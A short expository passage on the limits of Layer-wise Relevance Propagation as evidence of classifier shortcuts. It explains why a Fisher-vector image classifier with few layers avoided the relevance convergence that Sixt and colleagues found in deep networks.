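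One success doesn't show how often LRP finds such shortcuts or how often it marks harmless details. The classifier also described each photograph by statistics of small image patches, called Fisher vectors, and classified these with a much simpler model than a deep network. Relevance had few layers to pass through, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in deep networks had little chance to occur.
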